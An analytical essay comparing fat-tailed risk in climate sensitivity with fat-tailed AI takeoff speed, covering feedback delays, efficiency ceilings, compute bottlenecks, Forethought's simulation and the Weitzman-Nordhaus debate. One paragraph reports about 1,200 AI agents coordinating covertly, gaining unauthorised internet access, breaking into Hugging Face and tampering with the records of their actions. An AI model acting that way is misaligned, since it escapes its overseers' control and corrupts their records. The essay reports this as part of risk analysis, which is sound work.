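| 18 | past the singularity | 14 | 16 |
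| 24 | past the singularity | 52 | 40 |
| 36 | past the singularity | about 4,800 | 256 |

The delayed explosion stays behind ordinary exponential growth for almost two years, mainly because a three-month lag slows growth a lot when software would otherwise double in less than five months. The flat start also exaggerates the gap a little.

Li and colleagues point out that their proof covers only a loop in which all the feedback is delayed. If some improvements took effect at once, and that part of the loop was strong enough by itself, the singularity could return. Cheaper ways of running an existing model take effect almost at once. Ord would reply that nothing is quite instant, and that the fastest loops are also the most likely to run out of improvements.

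### Can the delay shrink?

The mathematics leaves open how far companies can shorten the slow steps, of which training is the most obvious. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note its publisher describes as rough, put the training run for a leading system at about three months.

Better algorithms can shorten training. When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a more capable system in the same time, or an equally capable one in half the time. Forethought's central estimate was that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If training time must also halve when the pace doubles, that requires a sixth doubling of software, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In the earlier notation, β(r − 1) falls from 1/5 to 1/6. It falls by more when feedback is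 strong. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining means it doubles with every two. But if β(r − 1) is positive without retraining, it stays positive with it, so the critical value is still r = 1.

A simple simulation in the same note gave a larger effect. In it, AI suddenly takes over research while training still lasts 100 days and software would otherwise double roughly every month. In the main case, the wait for the singularity rose from about 5 months to about 16. With 30-day training runs, the wait roughly doubled across the cases tested. The results differ because the 20% figure is based on companies gradually shortening their training runs as progress speeds up, while the simulation starts with long runs and fast research. Training time would therefore delay a sudden takeoff the most.

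Both calculations let training time fall without limit, so they satisfy Ord's first condition by assumption. Ord and Forethought agree on the mathematics, and Forethought does not expect training time to keep falling for ever. Their important disagreement is about how far it can fall. Cutting a 90-day run to one day takes six or seven halvings and uses up a 90-fold gain in efficiency that could otherwise have gone into capability. It also requires splitting the work among more chips at once. If some of the calculations must follow one another, halving the total number of calculations leaves the run more than half as long.

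Experiments raise the same problem. Forethought notes that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient, and infers that both could keep getting faster. But researchers have mostly used past gains to run larger experiments, not shorter ones. Producing data is another slow step. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought argues that once AI passes human level, it will have to produce better training data than any people have written, and expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it.

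Training runs could probably shorten from months to weeks, and perhaps to days for systems of a fixed capability. That is enough for a long acceleration, but it is not evidence that training time could keep falling towards zero.

### What each delay does to the tail

The next table compares the two delays. The climate figures use Roe and Baker's example and the one-layer ocean. The AI figures are for 12 months after full automation, with fixed hardware and the earlier log-normal distribution of r.

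| | Without delay | With delay |
|---|---|---|
| Warming: median | 3.4 °C | 2.3 °C after a century |
| Warming: 95th percentile | 8.8 °C | 3.0 °C after a century |
| Warming: chance above 8 °C | 6% | less than 1 in a billion after a century |
| Software efficiency: median | 11 times | 4.4 times with a three-month delay |
| Software efficiency: 95th percentile | past the singularity | 8 times with a three-month delay |
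| Chance that the singularity has passed | 25% | none |

Over a century, the ocean reduces a power-law tail to a modest spread. A fixed three-month delay similarly narrows the spread of AI progress over a year, and it removes the 25% of cases in which the undelayed equation gave no finite answer. But efficiency still climbs steeply with r. At the one-in-a-thousand level, where r is 3.3, software is about 60 times as efficient after a year. Because efficiency at a given date rises at least exponentially with r, the log-normal distribution of r still gives efficiency an infinite mean and a tail that falls more slowly than any power law. That tail comes from the assumption that r has no upper limit. If r cannot exceed 3, for example, efficiency at any date has an upper limit too.

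A delay that shrinks with progress leaves more of the original tail in place. If retraining doubled every wait for the singularity, as it did in the simulation with 30-day runs, the chance of a singularity within a year would fall from 25% to 5%. If it tripled every wait, the chance would fall to about 1%. These figures are rough because the simulation assumed faster research than the example does. The growth rate would still have a fat tail, with less probability in it, as long as the delay kept shrinking.

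The two delays also differ in the extreme cases. The ocean delays warming longest when climate sensitivity is high, which gives governments centuries to lower the concentration of carbon dioxide. AI research has no such protection, because a high r brings rapid progress early, and a company can use the resulting efficiency gains to shorten its next training run.

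## How do ceilings and bottlenecks limit a takeoff?

Most of the takeoff calculations so far hold r constant, even as software becomes thousands or millions of times as efficient. But r could fall because software nears the best possible efficiency, because experiments need scarce computing power, or because some research tasks still need people. A fall in r would matter most for the extreme outcomes, since a singularity requires r to stay above one throughout.

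### How much better can software get?

Software efficiency must have an upper limit on any given hardware, since no software could make a pocket calculator think as well as an expert. Ord lists several places where progress might level off. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. But AI could stall long before that, either because neural networks reach their limits or because there is too little training data on skills that people can't easily put into words. Two intelligence explosions could therefore stop at very different levels.

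How r declines can matter more than how high the ceiling is. In the earlier example with r = 1.386, the singularity comes after 16.7 months. Suppose efficiency cannot exceed a million times its starting value, which is about 20 doublings away. If r stays at 1.386, software hits that ceiling about two days before the singularity would have come, so the ceiling makes no difference for more than 16 months. Suppose instead that r falls by an equal amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling, while λ stays at 1.4. Then r drops below one before the sixth doubling, and growth peaks at about 2.3 times its starting rate, when software is only about 50 times as efficient as at the start.

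In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate the distance to the ceiling. The human brain does roughly 10²⁴ calculations while learning over a lifetime, and they assumed that the first AI able to do all AI research would need about 10²⁸ for training. That would leave room for a 10,000-fold improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Allowing for errors in both figures, they put this gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

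They then guessed how much more efficient than human learning the best possible learning could be:

| Source of improvement | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Far more data than a person meets in a lifetime | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Studying only relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
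| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the lowest guesses together gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the highest gives 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the 14 to 10 because some entries may count the same gain twice. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

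This whole range is very uncertain. The gains are unlikely to be all at their lowest or all at their highest. If they are independent, most combinations fall between about 7 and 11 orders of magnitude, so the paper's range of 4 to 10 for this part is rather low given the gains it lists. But even 6 orders of magnitude would far exceed the largest measured gain in training efficiency that Forethought found, which was about 100-fold over three years for systems matching GPT-2.

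### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher can run fewer experiments. The effect on progress depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra computing power, while if it is above one, they can make up for almost any shortage of computing power.

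The table shows total research effort when AI multiplies the number of researchers and computing power stays fixed. Effort starts at 1, with researchers and computing power equally important.

| Researchers multiplied by | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.9 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.98 | 7.5 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 512 | unlimited | unlimited |

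At an elasticity of 0.5, no number of AI researchers could more than double research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If it can easily replace researchers, companies should have responded by buying much more of it per employee. From 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On that estimate, limited computing power would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

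They then changed one assumption. An idea that works in a small system may fail in a large one, so useful experiments may have to grow with the largest training runs. If so, research depends on how many experiments a company can run near the largest scale, and the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but also make the largest systems more powerful, so the experiments have to grow too.

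The two results imply very different conditions for a software intelligence explosion:

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion with fixed computing power |
|---|---|
| Above one | λ/β is above one |
| Exactly one | λ/β multiplied by the share of research effort that comes from researchers is above one |
| Below one | ideas get easier to find as software improves (β is negative) |

The last condition is implausible. If it held, a fixed team of human researchers could cause an explosion without any help from AI.

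Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on how much computing power went into research, so they assumed it was always one third of the amount used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. With a constant ratio, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes in the data, so the data cannot show how companies respond when it does. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason. If the first estimate described research correctly, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have made no difference, but it made an enormous one.

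The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers can often predict from very small experiments how a large system will behave. Chan and colleagues expect that more research could improve these predictions. If a lab could replace each large experiment with one at a thousandth of the scale, it could run a thousand times as many. But this gain would happen only once, and in Whitfill and Wu's model it leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged. To escape the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. An elasticity slightly below one would also delay the bottleneck for a long time. At 0.9, research effort could rise up to 512-fold, which at λ = 0.6 would make progress about 40 times as fast.

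Data may also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on track to become too small after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. AI systems increasingly learn from their own attempts at problems with checkable answers, which works well for mathematics and code. This approach probably suits much of AI research too, since AI agents can quickly test whether a change helps. But in biology, answers often require slow, expensive experiments.

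### Tasks that still need people

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days of the work but not the other 10. If AI does its part 100 times as fast as people, the project takes 10.9 days. Making AI another 100 times as fast would save less than a day, while halving the human part would save 5 days. The two parts are complements, meaning that more of one cannot make up for a lack of the other.

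As in Tadepalli's model, the human part limits progress only if it shrinks too slowly. Suppose AI's part takes no time, and each finished project makes the human part of the next one 1% shorter. If the first project takes 10 days, the next takes 9.9, the one after that about 9.8, and so on, for a total of 1,000 days. Infinitely many projects would then finish in less than three years, even though each needs some human work. If the tenth project instead takes a tenth of the original 10 days, and the hundredth takes a hundredth, the total time has no limit and the number of finished projects grows exponentially. If the human part never falls below one day, research levels off at one project a day.

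Davidson and colleagues also found, in a more general network model, that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. Hard tasks therefore do not rule out an explosion, but this result gives no reason to expect automation to be that fast. Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will hold research back. Tadepalli's estimate of how quickly the human share is shrinking is the closest thing to a measurement, and it ranges from well below the critical value to far above it.

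Even fully automated research may include steps that must be done in sequence. In standard growth models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion no matter how many there already are. Epoch AI argues that this is implausible, because more researchers help only if the work can be split into useful tasks that are done at the same time and then recombined. If λ falls as the number of AI researchers grows, r falls too, and estimates of r based on a few thousand human researchers will be too high for a workforce of millions. Epoch AI still thinks that automating research will probably cause a technological explosion.

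### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden built the first two limits into a simulation of what happens after AI takes over all AI research. It assumes that the amount of computing power stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal reasons. Each run draws four numbers at random:

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
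| Returns to research, r, at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to extra parallel researchers, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance is equally likely to take any value in its range. The other three inputs are spread evenly on a log scale, so an initial speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32.

The initial speed-up is the jump in the pace of progress when AI takes over research. Forethought assumed that AI would replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much labour. In the paper's economic model, half of research effort comes from labour and half from computing power, and λ is 0.6. The extra copies speed up progress 2.8-fold and the faster thinking 5.5-fold, which multiply to about 15-fold. Five AI researchers surveyed gave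 estimates equivalent to a 10-fold speed-up of software when asked for the total, and 28-fold when asked about each source of improvement separately. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found the easiest improvements.

Their median for r starts from the same computer vision estimate as Forethought's earlier range, with further rough adjustments. The last adjustment already accounts for the ceiling by assuming that r falls by 0.17 for each order of magnitude of progress, from 1.7 to 1.2 by 2030.

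The simulation then advances one doubling of software at a time:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

After each doubling, r drops by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero at the limits. This r already allows for fixed computing power, because it counts only the half of research effort that comes from labour. The simulation uses equal shares and an elasticity of exactly one, which puts it between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If the second estimate is right, the simulation is much too optimistic.

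The results are in years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting both software and hardware. One such year is about a tenfold increase in the effective computing power used to train AI. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so making three years of progress in one year requires software to advance six times as fast as before.

With every input at its median, software at first doubles every 11 days. After about 15 doublings, or less than five months, r drops below one and progress starts to slow. At its fastest, software improves about 10 times as fast as before automation, compared with 8 times at the start. The fastest year contains about 4.3 years of progress, compared with 4 if the pace had never changed after the initial jump, so the feedback loop adds very little in this case.

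The full simulation covers a much wider range:

| Progress | Fits into one year | Fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

In two thirds of the runs where ten years of progress happens within one year, it also happens within four months. At that speed, progress over a year is limited mainly by how much improvement is left to find.

Davidson and Houlden also tried allowing for the time it takes to train new systems, which barely changed the results. In a second variant, AI speeds up research gradually over five years instead of all at once. Because this simulation starts earlier, when more easy improvements remain, they raised the median of r to 1.7 and the distance to the limits to 9–19 years. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year rose only to 59%, but the chance of at least ten rose to 32%.

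### What the ceiling does to the tail

Without a ceiling, any run with r above one ends in a singularity, and the last year before it contains an unlimited amount of progress. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one year is therefore 58%, the same as the chance that r is above one, and the chance doesn't fall even for a thousand years of progress. With a ceiling, no year can contain more progress than the amount left before the limits, so the distribution stops at 16 years of progress.

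The next table shows how the assumptions change the forecast. For simplicity, the calculation fixes the initial speed-up at 8 and p at 0.3. With the original ranges, it gives 58% and 17%, close to Forethought's 57% and 18%.

| Assumption | At least 3 years in one | At least 10 years in one | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ranges | 58% | 17% | 13 years |
| Median of r raised from 1.2 to 1.7 | 73% | 27% | 14 years |
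| Limits 6 to 30 years away | 59% | 33% | 23 years |
| r constant until software hits the limits | 63% | 33% | 15 years |
| r constant, no limits | 63% | 58% | infinite |

Raising r makes a moderate acceleration much more likely but barely moves the 95th percentile, because software soon reaches the limit of how far it can improve. Raising the upper bound on the distance to that limit from 16 to 30 years of progress adds ten years to the 95th percentile but hardly changes the chance of three years of progress in one year. Better estimates of r would therefore narrow the middle of the forecast but leave its top almost as uncertain.

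The ceiling makes the average finite on any scale, but on some scales the average is still useless. Measured in years of progress, it is below 16. But each year is a tenfold gain in effective computing power, so a 5% chance of 13 years or more adds at least 500 billion to the average gain in computing power. Almost all of that average comes from the few runs with the most distant limits.

Chan and colleagues calculate a tenfold acceleration by assuming that r stays at 1.386. If r instead falls steadily from 1.386 to zero, software must start at least 55 doublings (about 17 orders of magnitude) below its limits for progress to become ten times as fast. That distance is slightly more than the top of Forethought's range. Davidson and Houlden say that assuming a steady fall could be badly wrong in either direction, since r might drop much sooner or stay high until software is within a factor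 of ten of its limits.

### How much can guessed inputs support?

One critic objected that the paper's equations and simulation make the forecast look far better supported than it is. For example, the guess for a better learning algorithm was 3 to 30 times, and the critic saw no argument in the paper against 300 or 3 million. Readers who saw only the headline percentages could easily assume they were based on evidence about the limits.

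Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it approaches each input from several directions. Writing the assumptions as a simulation lets others replace them with their own. But he agreed that the distance to the limits was the weakest input and that his range for it was probably too narrow. He also added warnings to the paper, which now calls that distance "a massive remaining uncertainty".

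The criticism applies much more to some results than to others. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year depends on the initial speed-up and on r, for which there is some weak evidence, and hardly depends on the limits. The 18% chance of ten years of progress in one year depends heavily on the guessed limits, and nearly doubles if they may be as far as 30 years of progress away. Davidson and Houlden also conclude that progress won't be 30 times as fast over a year without a major change in how AI works. The simulation does not test that claim, because no run had more than 16 years of progress available.

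## Does a fat tail in warming or takeoff speed mean a fat tail in harm?

Whether a fat tail in warming or takeoff speed means a fat tail in harm depends on the harm function, the rule that turns a temperature or a growth rate into a loss. This function can make the tail fatter, thinner or irrelevant. DICE, a widely used economic model of climate change, estimates that 10 °C of warming would reduce world output by 19%, while *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2010) uses a formula that gives a loss of 91%. We therefore can't infer much about harm from a forecast of warming alone.

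### How a harm function reshapes a tail

Suppose X has a fat tail with index a, and harm is X raised to the power m. Harm exceeds h whenever X exceeds h^(1/m), so

P(harm > h) ≈ c / h^(a/m)

If harm grows as the m-th power of a variable with tail index a, the tail index of harm is a/m. For example, if warming has an index of one and harm grows as its square, harm has an index of one half, and the probability of exceeding a given level of harm falls by only 29% each time that level doubles. Harm can also have an infinite mean when the underlying variable has a finite mean. Squaring a variable with an index of 1.5 lowers the index to 0.75, and the mean is infinite when the index is one or less.

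If harm has a maximum, its mean cannot exceed that maximum, however fat the tail of X.

| Harm | If X has a fat tail with index a | If P(X > x) falls as e^(−λx) |
|---|---|---|
| Has a maximum | finite mean | finite mean |
| Logarithm of X | thin tail | thin tail |
| Xᵐ | fat tail, index a/m | thin tail |
| e^(bX) | fatter than any power law | fat tail, index λ/b |

The same model can give a finite or an infinite mean harm, depending on whether harm is measured as lost output or lost welfare. In DICE, the share of output lost at a warming of T is bT²/(1 + bT²), with b about 0.0024. This share never reaches 100%, so its mean is finite. But economists usually treat a lost dollar as worse for the poor than for the rich. A common version assumes that halving someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth four times as much to them, which is called a relative risk aversion of 2. Under that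 assumption, the welfare loss from DICE's formula is bT², which has no maximum. If warming had a tail index of one, the expected welfare loss would be infinite.

A fat tail in warming can be unimportant if high temperatures do only mild damage. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considered an economy that grows by 2% a year for two centuries and then loses 19% of its output to 10 °C of warming. It ends up 44 times as large as today instead of 55 times, which is equivalent to growing at 1.9% a year. He concluded that a fat tail in temperature matters little unless harm rises much more steeply with temperature than this.

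Nobody knows how steep the damage function should be. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) preferred a formula in which consumption shrinks exponentially with T². With the same coefficient b as DICE, it gives a loss of 21% at 10 °C, close to DICE's 19%. The two formulas differ substantially only at implausibly high temperatures, such as 30 °C, where Weitzman's gives a loss of 88% and DICE's gives 68%, so we can't use evidence from small amounts of warming to choose between them.

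### The dismal theorem

In his 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, Weitzman derived a fat tail from statistical uncertainty, rather than by dividing by a distance to a critical value. He assumed that the logarithm of future consumption, after climate damage, follows a bell curve whose spread economists must estimate from limited data. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the data turns the bell curve into a Student's t distribution, which has a power-law tail. The tail's index is n + k, where n is the number of observations and k measures the strength of earlier knowledge.

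The value of an extra unit of consumption, however, grows exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the expected value of a guaranteed extra unit in the future is infinite. More data raise the index of the power-law tail, but the expected value stays infinite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means society should give up almost everything to make the future slightly safer.

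He did not take it literally. To get a finite answer, he put a floor under consumption and tied its level to how much people would pay to avoid a small chance of death, or of the end of civilisation. The next table shows the calculated effect of the floor in his model, for a risk aversion of 2 and a spread of 0.5 in the logarithm of consumption. Each figure is the value of a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption, as a multiple of its value if future consumption were certain to equal today's.

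| Knowledge of the spread (n + k) | Floor at 1% of today's consumption | Floor at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 540 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Spread known exactly | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The theorem holds for any finite amount of data, but in this example it matters only when there is very little data. The answer depends almost entirely on an arbitrary floor at n + k = 3, but the floor makes no visible difference at n + k = 30. Weitzman recognised that the theorem matters less as knowledge accumulates, and argued that climate change is a case where we know little.

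The dismal theorem's fat tail differs from Roe and Baker's, which is in temperature and comes from dividing by 1 − f. Better data raise the index of the dismal theorem's tail, but they reduce the probability in Roe and Baker's tail and leave its index at one. Weitzman was only partly right to suggest that both tails ultimately come from the difficulty of learning about events outside our experience. Lack of experience explains why it is hard to rule out an f close to one, but dividing by 1 − f would produce a fat tail even if we knew the mean and spread of f exactly.

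### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

William Nordhaus, the economist who created DICE, argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive to cover many real uncertainties. He developed the criticism in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). Among other things, he objected to the assumption that the value of an extra dollar becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. This assumption implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 to the power of a million.

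Nordhaus also showed that if consumption has a power-law tail near zero, expected harm is infinite only if the tail is fat enough or people are risk-averse enough. This is the a/m rule again, with risk aversion as the power m. To estimate how fat the tail is, he looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in 1.1% of the country-years. He estimated power-law exponents of roughly 2.3 to 4.5, and judged that infinite expected harm would require more risk aversion than economists normally observe.

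This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nordhaus appears to have measured the declines in logarithms, and if the logarithm of a quantity has a power-law tail, the quantity itself has an infinite expectation whatever the tail index, as in the dismal theorem. Also, a ruined country can trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them, which would not help in a global collapse.

Pindyck accepted that the distribution of warming may well have a fat tail, and mentioned Roe and Baker's feedback mechanism as one way to get it. He objected only to inferring a fat tail in harm from a fat tail in warming. The value of an extra dollar may become enormous in a catastrophe, but he saw no reason for it to become infinite. He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. The table applies his damage formula with a risk aversion of 2,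 and assumes that the value of an extra dollar stops rising at some temperature.

| Value stops rising at | Expected value of an extra dollar, thin tail | Expected value, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 8 °C | 12.2 | 11.0 |
| 10 °C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15 °C | 13.0 | 17 |
| 50 °C | 13.0 | 39 |
| Never | 13 | infinite |

With a limit at 8 °C, the thin-tailed distribution gives the higher expected value because it has more probability at moderately high temperatures. So Pindyck was right that a fat tail does not automatically justify stronger policy. But the last column also supports Weitzman's reply to such objections in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Although a limit removes the infinity, the result still depends on where the analyst sets the limit, and nobody knows where it should be.

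The result in Weitzman's own example depends heavily on how much a society values survival. He calculated that a society would give up 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of extinction if it valued survival at 1,000 times annual consumption per person. At 100 times, the same formula gives 33%.

Nordhaus also proposed a physical upper limit on climate sensitivity of about 12 °C. He based it on ice cores covering 400,000 years, which show how temperature and carbon dioxide changed together. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, a simple fit to these records overstates climate sensitivity, so he treated the result as an upper bound. Weitzman had already anticipated this kind of objection. Even if physics limits the temperature, nobody can put a comparable limit on the damage at 12 °C.

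Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagreed about waiting. Nordhaus thought governments could learn and correct their policies as they went along. Weitzman replied that about 35% of the carbon dioxide we emit is still in the air after a century and 20% after a thousand years, so a correction might come too late. The oceans' slow response gives some time but does not remove the gas.

Weitzman's case for caution holds up better than his numbers. He assumed a 5% chance that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 10 °C of warming, including the effect of carbon released by thawing soils and seabeds. In recent estimates of climate sensitivity, the chance of even 8 °C is below 1%. Those estimates exclude the carbon releases, which would raise the chance. Weitzman used an estimate that the releases add 0.067 to the feedback factor f, which would raise a sensitivity of 5 °C, the top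 of the IPCC's very likely range, to about 7 °C.

### From faster AI progress to harm

There is no equivalent of DICE for AI takeoff. Chan and colleagues instead describe three ways faster growth in AI capabilities could increase risk, and the risk depends on speed differently in each.

First, AI capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. In computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI.

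A simple formula shows why the difference matters. Suppose a defence takes d years to build today, capabilities start growing v times as fast, and AI speeds up work on the defence by a factor of v^θ. While people build the defence, capabilities advance by

d × v^(1−θ)

years of progress at today's pace. For a two-year project and tenfold growth, that is 20 years of progress if AI does not help with the defence at all (θ = 0), 6.3 years if θ is 0.5, and two years, as now, if θ is 1. If θ is above one, faster growth leaves society better protected. A fat tail in the growth rate with an index of one becomes a tail with an index of 1/(1−θ) in the gap, so at θ = 0.5 the index is 2 and the mean is finite.

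Second, people could lose oversight of AI research. As they do less of the work, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. A badly behaved system could then corrupt the training of its successors. Chan and colleagues give the example of about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete security tests separately. They coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

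This danger comes mainly from automation and only partly from speed. If r is below one, progress could slow down even if AI takes over all AI research, but people would be no better at supervising the AI. A slow takeoff can therefore end just as badly.

Slow growth can even add to the danger if it prolongs a risky period. For example, a hypothetical 2% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to 33% over twenty years, compared with 10% for a single year that is five times as dangerous. Slower progress helps only if people use the extra time to lower the yearly risk.

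Third, a fast takeoff could weaken checks on power. A state with a modest military lead might turn it into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. This risk depends directly on the growth rate, because the same head start gives a larger lead when capabilities grow faster. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are four months behind the best closed ones. If that delay stayed the same while capabilities grew ten times as fast, the gap would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace.

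The paper also gives reasons why the harm might be smaller. AI could become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it does in others, which would leave more time to respond. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could keep even very capable systems from changing the world quickly. AI could also speed up safety research, new capabilities could spread widely enough to preserve the balance of power, and some advances could favour defenders. The paper does not estimate how likely any of this is, so it shows that fast growth could be dangerous but not how harm depends on the growth rate.

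The exact growth rate hardly matters for the worst outcomes. Harm cannot exceed extinction, at least if we count only the people alive at the time, so if growth a hundred times as fast as today's would cause extinction, growth a thousand times as fast could not do more harm. Expected harm then depends on how likely growth is to exceed what society can handle. In the simple model with constant r and no delays, the equation has a 25% chance of breaking down within a year of full automation. That probability matters much more for expected harm than the tail index of the remaining cases, although delays and ceilings would lower the probability.

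### Time to prepare

The other fat tail in AI takeoff is in the wait for the singularity. With hardware fixed and r just above one, the singularity could be decades away, and the average wait is infinite. This might seem to leave plenty of time to prepare.

A fat tail in warming or takeoff speed does not mean a fat tail in harm, because extra time stops being useful once the safeguards are finished. If safeguards take P years to build and the wait is T years, society is short of time by P − T years when T is less than P, and has no shortfall otherwise. If the safeguards take two years, a wait of fifty years is no better than a wait of five. The average wait is infinite only because of very long waits, which add nothing to the shortfall.

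Planners need to know how likely the singularity is to come soon after full automation. In the same simple model, it comes within two years in 47% of cases. Safeguards that take two years to put in place would therefore be too late almost half the time if work on them began only at full automation. Dangerous capabilities would probably arrive before the singularity. Chan and colleagues reasonably conclude that governments should prepare in advance and decide which measures to activate as evidence arrives.

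### Must someone who worries about one tail worry about the other?

Economists raised this question about AI before anyone compared the two feedbacks. Nordhaus argued that the dismal theorem would also apply to many other dangers. His list, quoted in *Decision theory and the doom scenario of climate catastrophe* (2016), includes "runaway computer systems" and "enslavement by advanced robots". He took this as a reason to doubt the theorem, because people who accepted it would be overwhelmed by anxiety about every conceivable disaster. Weitzman called this argument guilt by association. If several catastrophes have fat tails, each deserves its own rough estimate, and climate change is no safer because the others exist.

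Weitzman included runaway computer systems in his list of about half a dozen serious candidates for disaster, but he ranked climate change above the rest. He gave reasons for ranking asteroids and modified crops lower, but none for computers. Astronomers know a lot about how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and natural selection has already tested countless genetic combinations, which makes a disaster from modified crops unlikely.

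Wagner and Weitzman (2015), in *How does climate stack up against other worst case scenarios*, put the probability of robots taking over the world at "very, very small", mainly because it has never happened. This contradicts the dismal theorem, in which a lack of past observations makes the tail fatter. Weitzman had also argued in 2009 that climate change was so worrying because nobody had ever added greenhouse gases to the air this quickly, so it is inconsistent to treat the lack of precedent for a robot takeover as a reason to consider it negligible.

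The best argument for treating the two tails alike is that the reasoning people use to defend strong climate policy also applies to AI takeoff. They say that the feedback may be stronger than the central estimate, that nobody can rule out an extreme result, and that the harm would be great enough to justify acting on a small probability. Estimates of r also lie closer to the critical value than estimates of f do. Even if Tadepalli's estimate of r were centred on 0.5, there would be a 6% chance that r is above one, about the same as the chance of more than 8 °C of warming in Roe and Baker's example. The US government chose Roe and Baker's distribution for its estimate of the social cost of carbon.

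The best argument against comparing the two tails is that their probabilities mean different things. Several kinds of physical evidence constrain f, but r comes from a model that nobody has tested under full automation, so the model's 6% chance of an explosion can't be taken as the actual probability. Very high warming is also harmful almost by itself, while fast AI progress is catastrophic only if someone misuses the systems or loses control of them and the defences fail.

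A society also could not follow a rule that required an extreme response to every possible catastrophe. If it gave up 83% of its consumption to avoid one small chance of extinction, it could not give up the same amount again to avoid another. It would have to compare the risks and consider how much each policy would reduce them.

The argument against justifies different probabilities and policies for AI and climate, but not dismissing AI risk altogether. Poor evidence about r is a reason to distrust any precise figure, including a very low one. Someone who takes the climate tail seriously can consistently worry less about AI if they have grounds to think that r is well below one, that progress will soon hit a limit, or that defences will keep up. Dismissing AI risk because the scenario sounds strange or has never happened would be inconsistent.

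Someone worried about AI can consistently give little weight to 10 °C of warming, because the evidence against it has improved since 2007 and such temperatures would take centuries to arrive. They still have reason to take climate change seriously. Recent estimates leave a 3% to 4% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 5 °C, and the harm expected from about 3 °C of warming is a reason to cut emissions even without a fat tail.
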